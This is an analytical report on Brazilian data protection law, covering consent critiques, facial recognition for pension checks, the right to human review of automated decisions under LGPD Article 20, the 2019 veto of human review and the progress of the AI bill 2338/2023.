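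INSS gave no breakdown by gender or race, and Serpro said it could not compile statistics on false matches without monitoring its clients' data. Silva and Varon replied that Serpro could have measured errors in its own pilot tests. The American standards institute NIST, which Serpro cited as its model, had already tested 189 algorithms and found that most had different error rates for different demographic groups.

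Silva and Varon asked what happens to people whose faces change during transition in *Threats in the usage of facial recognition technologies for authenticating transgender identities*, an English summary of the study. Serpro had said that a match was highly probable above 93 per cent similarity, but that does not explain what the system does below that level. The study describes the case of a black trans student in the Federal District who lost her student travel pass after the buses' system failed to recognise her, and who did not get it back on appeal. Her case shows that a recognition error can leave someone without a travel pass even after an appeal, but a single case cannot show that the system fails trans people more often. Biometric Update's *Rights group says there's no transparency in face biometrics use* noted that Coding Rights did not accuse Serpro of writing discriminatory algorithms.

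Silva and Varon applied the 2019 argument to the government's own app, gov.br, which people can use only if they accept its terms. The two concluded that without the power to say no, "não há consentimento real" (there is no real consent). Whether people can say no depends on what alternatives they have. The INSS pilot was meant to spare pensioners a trip to the bank, so those who could still go had a way to refuse, though an unattractive one during the pandemic. The argument becomes much stronger if the government closes the other route.

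### What would replace consent?

Consent is only one of the LGPD's legal bases, and a ministry can usually rely on its power to carry out public policy instead. This is the most serious objection to Varon and Peña's argument, because the state could accept their whole critique of consent and process data without asking for it. They answer that officials also define the "public interest" without involving the people affected, and they ask whose interest is served by a system that automates historical inequalities.

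The answer is only partly convincing. Elected legislatures decide public policy, and poor people vote, but a law that creates a benefit rarely specifies which databases a ministry may combine or how it should score applicants. Officials and contractors settle those details later, and applicants have little say. The complaint is therefore about participation in government, which better consent forms cannot provide.

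Businesses had also attacked consent, for other reasons. At the 2017 panel in Rio, Bialer argued for regulating risk instead, citing a forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Miriam Wimmer, from the science and technology ministry, agreed that rules relying entirely on consent were fragile, because people tire of being asked for it. She favoured building privacy into products and encouraging codes of conduct.

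Doneda replied that if lawmakers removed consent, they had to replace it with something. He saw consent as one way of giving people control over their data and would welcome another that did the same. Monteiro wanted to keep consent as the main support of self-determination while improving how companies ask for it. He also warned that "legitimate interest" must not become a blank cheque. According to Barbosa, Flávia Lefèvre of Proteste, who moderated the panel, said that consent had to be a premise if people were to trust the digital environment.

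Teixeira's call for informational self-determination had also rested on individual choice. Two years later, Peña and Varon criticised this model for assuming that everyone is equally free to choose. The two positions are compatible, since someone can prefer consent to a weaker rule and still find it inadequate. However, Doneda's warning applies especially to Peña and Varon's critique, because criticism of consent mainly helps controllers who don't want to ask for it if it offers no replacement.

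Peña and Varon discuss at length one possible replacement for consent, proposed by the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum. She would set limits on how data may flow in each area of life, such as health or education, instead of trying to perfect consent. Such limits would protect people who cannot refuse, because the data controller would have to follow them whatever those people had signed. This approach would fit Peña and Varon's premises at least as well as the remedy they chose.

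### Collective consent

Varon and Peña want consent to be collective. Their model is the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 10 forbids states from relocating Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent and an agreement on fair compensation, with the option of return where possible. Varon and Peña read this as consent that is collective, ongoing and revocable, and ask why it could not extend to data processing and AI. Affected groups would take part from the moment someone proposes a system, and could conclude that nobody should build it.

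The declaration is good support for the idea that consent should be collective and prior. It is weaker support for revocability, because an option to return home after a relocation is not the same as a right to cancel the agreement. Varon and Peña also acknowledge in a footnote that states negotiated the declaration, and that critics ask why Indigenous peoples should merely consent to terms that others have set when they could shape the terms themselves.

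Another problem is who would give the consent. Indigenous peoples often have a territory, a shared history and institutions that can decide for them, but the main thing the people scored by SISBÉN have in common is that the state has put them in the same database. Ahmed suggests that people in a safer position may have a duty to say no on behalf of, or alongside, those who cannot safely do so. That is a reason for solidarity, but it doesn't give an organisation like Coding Rights a mandate to decide for benefit recipients. Brazil's social assistance councils, which divide their seats equally between government and civil society, might be a better place to start if recipients held enough of the seats.

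Varon and Peña do not say what would happen to people who disagree with their group's decision. Suppose a council of pensioners approved facial recognition for proof of life. A trans pensioner who feared the system would reject her could no longer refuse it herself. If the council said no, a pensioner who could barely walk would have to keep travelling to the bank. Withdrawing consent raises similar questions, since the group's members would still need their pensions paid the next month.

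Comparing data to the body complicates the case for collective consent. A community cannot consent to sex on behalf of one of its members, and the feminist principle "my body is mine" is a claim to individual control, even when women make it together. If data are an extension of the body, collective consent can add to individual consent but not replace it. A workable version might let the group block a system, while letting each person refuse an approved system and get the same benefit another way. *A proteção de dados pessoais e seus desafios regulatórios*, a 2019 article in the University of São Paulo's law journal, likewise treats the collective dimension of privacy as a complement to individual control.

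### Collective action in court

Article 22 of the LGPD already allows data subjects to defend their rights in court individually or collectively, using Brazil's existing rules for collective suits. Under those rules, public prosecutors, public defenders and associations can sue on behalf of a group. Zanatta's doctoral thesis, *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* (2023), is about the tension between the individual and collective sides of data protection.

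A collective suit avoids some of the problems of collective consent. The association that sues needs legal standing rather than every member's agreement, and a defeat does not generally prevent individuals from suing over their own losses. A collective suit also helps people who could not afford a lawyer or would never discover the misuse on their own. But it usually comes after the state has designed the system, and a judge decides the outcome, so the people affected may have no more say in the suit than they had in the system's design.

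Organisations were already using the courts in this way when Silva and Varon did their research, but through constitutional actions rather than Article 22. One action sought a Supreme Court order suspending the sharing of licence data with ABIN. The national bar association challenged the 2019 decree behind the sharing, which also let federal bodies exchange personal data more widely. Silva and Varon thought public pressure might have led to the withdrawal of the traffic department's authorisation, but the decree remained in force, so other agencies could still request the same photographs.

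## Automated decisions and the governance of AI

Article 20 of the LGPD lets data subjects request a review of any decision, such as whether they get a loan, that affects their interests and is based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The article expressly includes decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality.

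The European regulation covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so Article 20 of the LGPD is broader in this respect. But the word "solely" in Article 20 excludes decisions in which an employee takes a real part, and the LGPD does not specify how much the employee has to do.

On request, the controller must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

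Idec described Article 20 as a form of due process against machine errors. Its slides for a 2019 hearing in Congress, *Tratamento de dados no setor privado, tratamento automatizado*, list four rights under the article: to information about the criteria, to object to the decision, to human review, and to ask the authority for an audit. This was a generous reading, since the article does not mention a right to object. The right to human review was already in dispute.

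### A loan refused by a score

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 5,000 reais. A credit bureau gives her a score of 480, and the bank's system rejects everyone below 500 without involving an employee. She can ask the bank and the bureau what data they hold on her and have errors corrected. She can also ask the bank for its criteria and for a review of the decision. Idec pointed out that Brazil's law on credit histories, the Lei do Cadastro Positivo, gives her similar rights. The Superior Court of Justice has held that credit bureaus can score people without their consent, but must tell them on request which personal information they used and where it came from.

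These rights may be enough if the bureau has recorded a debt that she had already paid. The bureau deletes the debt, her score rises to 510, and the system approves the loan. But suppose the data are correct, and she missed three payments because she was in hospital. The bank can review the decision by running the same program on the same data, which will produce 480 again. She cannot insist that an employee consider her stay in hospital. She also cannot demand the loan, or the scoring formula if it is a trade secret. The ANPD can decline to carry out an audit, and Article 20 provides for audits only to look for discrimination, not for rules that are merely unreasonable.

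If an employee signs every refusal, the bank can argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated and that Article 20 does not apply. The applicant would keep her rights to see and correct her data, but could lose the review and some of the explanation. A token human role could therefore leave her worse off than a fully automated decision. An employee who signs 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, hardly enough to read the file.

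A sensible regulator would treat a signature as a human decision only if the employee had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. The applicant could also argue that the score itself is the automated decision, whoever signs the refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this argument against a German credit bureau, for cases where lenders rely heavily on the score. The argument should be easier to make in Brazil, because Article 20 mentions credit profiles.

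### How Brazil lost human review

The LGPD that Congress passed in 2018 gave people a right to review of automated decisions "por pessoa natural" (by a natural person). Temer's provisional measure 869 deleted these words. The joint committee on the measure discussed the change on 16 April 2019, when it heard Diogo Moyses Rodrigues of Idec and representatives of the banking federation, the central bank and Brasscom, according to Congresso Nacional's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião da CMMPV 869/2018* (2019).

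Idec presented the choice as one between human review and review by the same algorithms that had made the mistake. It argued that algorithms are literal and cannot reflect or weigh considerations, and that consumers know far less than the companies that process their data. A company could also use a second program or check the data first, but the measure did not require it to do either.

Congress restored human review in a more flexible form. A new paragraph required a person to carry out the review, under rules that the ANPD would write based on the controller's nature and size or the volume of its processing. President Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019. He argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unviable, especially those of start-ups. He also thought it would disrupt credit analysis and so reduce the supply of credit, affecting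 inflation and monetary policy.

Overriding a veto takes an absolute majority in both houses. Congress overrode Bolsonaro's veto of the suspension penalties but let his veto of the human participation requirement in Article 20 stand. Borges and Faleiros Júnior (2021) note in *Decolonial thinking in Brazil* that the article has not required human participation since.

The veto's argument about cost depends on how many people would ask for a review. If a lender refused 100,000 applications a month and 1 per cent of those applicants asked for a review, 15-minute reviews would take 250 hours a month, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. More people might ask, and some reviews would take longer, but it is hard to see how the cost could affect inflation.

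A better argument for Bolsonaro's veto was that Article 20 is broad. It covers decisions that affect people's interests, which arguably include a video platform's recommendations, and nobody needs an employee to reconsider those. But this was a reason to limit human review to serious decisions, not to abolish it. The vetoed paragraph already let the ANPD adjust the requirement, though by the controller's size and volume of data rather than by what was at stake for the person. Those criteria could miss a small start-up that makes very damaging decisions.

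### When does a decision need a person?

Wimmer, by then a director of the ANPD, and Doneda proposed a better criterion in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas* (2021). They distinguish two kinds of failure. The first is simple error, as when cameras at a Scottish football ground kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball. Better data and programming can, in principle, reduce such errors. The second arises when decisions depend on values or perceptions that a machine cannot measure. Wimmer and Doneda think human involvement in these decisions can be an ethical requirement, whatever the error rate.

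They would therefore require more human involvement when a decision affects fundamental rights, may discriminate or is hard to reverse, and less when the system is transparent, open to audit and unlikely to do much harm. They do not settle when in the process a person should step in.

This is more convincing than either a universal right or the veto. It would require a person to review the loss of a welfare benefit, but not a film recommendation. The small loan falls in between, because the applicant can try another bank, unless all the banks use the same bureau. But if controllers classify the risk themselves, they have the same conflict of interest that Varon and Nunes saw in incident reporting. Transparency only partly replaces human review. The applicant would learn that missed payments lowered her score, but she would still have nobody to tell about the hospital.

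Cardoso (2020), in *Decisões automatizadas e a (in)efetiva tutela dos direitos e garantias fundamentais*, argues that the loss of human review also threatens the right to an explanation. The two rights are legally separate, and the duty to explain survived the veto. But she may be right in practice, because a company that never has to reconsider its decisions has less reason to employ people who understand them.

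In May 2025 the ANPD took up these questions in Technical Note 12/2025, which summarises 124 responses from companies, civil society, academics and public bodies to a consultation on AI and automated decisions. Furtado reports in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that many respondents wanted human review to be meaningful rather than symbolic. Several said that the reviewer must be able to understand the decision and, if necessary, reverse it. That requirement would address the problem of the employee who signs 300 refusals a day, but the note is not binding. It was meant to prepare rules on Article 20, and the ANPD finished neither of the regulatory projects it had planned to publish that year.

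### Data protection as a foundation

The main argument for building AI governance on data protection is that Brazil already has a data protection law. The ANPD used it to stop Meta's AI training and World's payments for iris scans, without needing an AI law. The LGPD's individual rights and impact reports also apply to ministries, not only companies. Borges and Faleiros Júnior add that Article 2 names human rights among the law's foundations, and they want such principles to guide the development of algorithms. That is a reasonable aim, but a developer who agrees with the principle may still not know what to do differently.

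Coalizão Direitos na Rede, whose listed members included Coding Rights, made a similar complaint in June 2022, when a commission of jurists was preparing an AI bill for the Senate. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed Bill No. 21 of 2020, which consisted mostly of principles. In its submission, the coalition objected that a regulator cannot enforce a law that contains no obligations. It wanted binding duties of transparency, a right to an explanation and a right to human review.

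The coalition praised the LGPD as a model but did not think it was enough, because AI can cause harm that has nothing to do with personal data. It proposed banning five uses of AI outright and letting a regulator add others. The LGPD deals with these uses very unevenly:

| Use the coalition wanted to ban | What the LGPD can do about it |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public spaces | Applies to companies such as football clubs, but largely exempts the police |
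| Predictive policing | Largely exempt |
| Autonomous weapons | Exempt as national defence |
| Emotion recognition | Stricter rules if it uses biometric data, but no ban |
| Social scoring | A right to ask for review of an automated score, but no ban |

The first three are probably the most dangerous, and they fall largely within the exemptions for public security and defence. An AI law based only on the LGPD would have the same gap.

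The coalition also wanted impact assessments to cover all human rights and to consider effects on groups as well as individuals. Developers or users of AI would assess a system when they began to design it, when they finished it, after any substantial change, before buying or using it, and periodically after that. Affected groups would take part from the start, and the public could read the results, except for trade secrets. The coalition opposed a general rule that victims must prove fault, because victims can rarely find out what went wrong inside an AI system.

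The paper was less definite about who should enforce the law. It questioned whether Brazil should create a new authority for every new technology, but warned that without an independent, properly funded body the law might have no effect in practice. Giving the work to the ANPD would avoid creating another authority, but would address the second concern only if the ANPD got enough staff.

The coalition asked Congress to let developers mine copyrighted texts and images to train AI, at least for research, development and innovation, provided they followed the LGPD when the material contained personal data.

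### Whether to build a system at all

Varon and Peña first ask whether anyone should build such a system at all, the question they raised about Chile's Alerta Niñez. Drawing on Nissenbaum and the legal scholar Julia Powles, they argue that trying to make a system fairer can distract from that question. They also ask who should take part in the decision and how the builders would remain accountable.

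Their clearest example comes from Salta, in northern Argentina, where Microsoft and the local government developed a system to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout. In 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said it was possible to tell from a girl's name and address, five or six years ahead, that she was "86% predestined" to become pregnant as a teenager.

Varon and Peña report that critics found statistical errors and unsuitable data, and pointed out that families may not report unwanted pregnancies. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found nearly identical records in the training and test data, so the test partly measured how well the system had memorised its training data. Even if the system really were 86 per cent accurate, most of the girls it flagged could be girls who would not become pregnant. If 100 girls out of 1,000 will become pregnant and the system classifies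 86 per cent of each group correctly, it flags 86 of those 100 and 126 of the other 900.

Better statistics would answer these objections but not Varon and Peña's main one, that the system discriminated against the poor and drew attention away from policies that guarantee access to sexual and reproductive rights. They ask why nobody has built a system to predict which rich young politicians will become corrupt. The comparison is rhetorical, but their point is fair, because somebody chose to make predictions about poor girls before anyone collected the data.

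According to Varon and Peña, other parts of Argentina, Colombia and Brazil later adopted the programme. In Brazil, Article 20 would probably not help a girl the programme flagged. She might never find out, and if a social worker decided whether to visit her, the decision would not be solely automated.

Other parts of the LGPD would be more useful. The law allows controllers to process only the data they need for their purpose, forbids discriminatory processing, and requires them to act in children's best interests. A city can offer contraception and sex education to every teenager without predicting anything, so it would struggle to show that it needs predictions. Data protection law can therefore sometimes answer Varon and Peña's question, at least where a less intrusive policy would work as well.

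The LGPD largely takes the controller's purpose as given and requires the processing to be lawful and necessary for that purpose. It cannot settle in general the political question of whether a government should treat poor girls' pregnancies as a risk to manage. A system that used only neighbourhood averages could also stigmatise a district without processing anyone's personal data.

Varon and Peña ask whether a system should be built at all, but they give no test for deciding. Some predictive systems may direct help to people whom officials would otherwise miss, so refusing to build them can also do harm. The coalition's proposals partly supply a procedure. They would ban the worst uses and have the rest assessed at the design stage, when it is still easy to decide against building them. But the organisation that wants the system would normally run the assessment. Unless someone else can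 reject the project, the organisation will tend to ask how to build the system rather than whether to.

### The AI bill

The jurists' work led to bill no. 2338 of 2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, with rules that depend on a system's level of risk. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. This is close to what Wimmer and Doneda proposed. The woman refused a loan would benefit only if her bank's system counted as high-risk.

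The Senate's text also requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. It bans some of the uses on the coalition's list but lets the police use live facial recognition in public in several situations, so the coalition would get only part of what it asked for in 2022.

The ANPD would coordinate a national system of AI regulation (SIA), in which other regulators would remain responsible for their own sectors. The government has since proposed a companion bill to create the SIA, according to Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026). Because this bill comes from the president, it avoids the objection on which Temer vetoed the original ANPD. According to the same newspaper commentary, the main bill is meant to provide predictability but could have the opposite effect if unchanged. The industry federation FIEMG (2025), however, thought the lack of a specific AI law was itself creating legal uncertainty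 for companies.

The Chamber has been slow to act. Its special committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025, which the coalition member Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported.

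*Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) reports that Ribeiro, the AI bill's rapporteur, favoured looser obligations for companies in late November. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused him of emptying the bill of content while supporting tax breaks for data centres. That record shows the rapporteur's sympathies, but not what his report will contain. In early December the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets, but had still not voted on the AI bill.

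Two narrower bills have advanced in the Chamber's science and technology committee. One would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It could restore much of what Bolsonaro vetoed, though consumer law would not help people scored by the police or a welfare ministry. The other would state that data protection rules apply to data used by AI systems, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports. This would change little for personal data, since the ANPD has already applied the LGPD to Meta's AI training.
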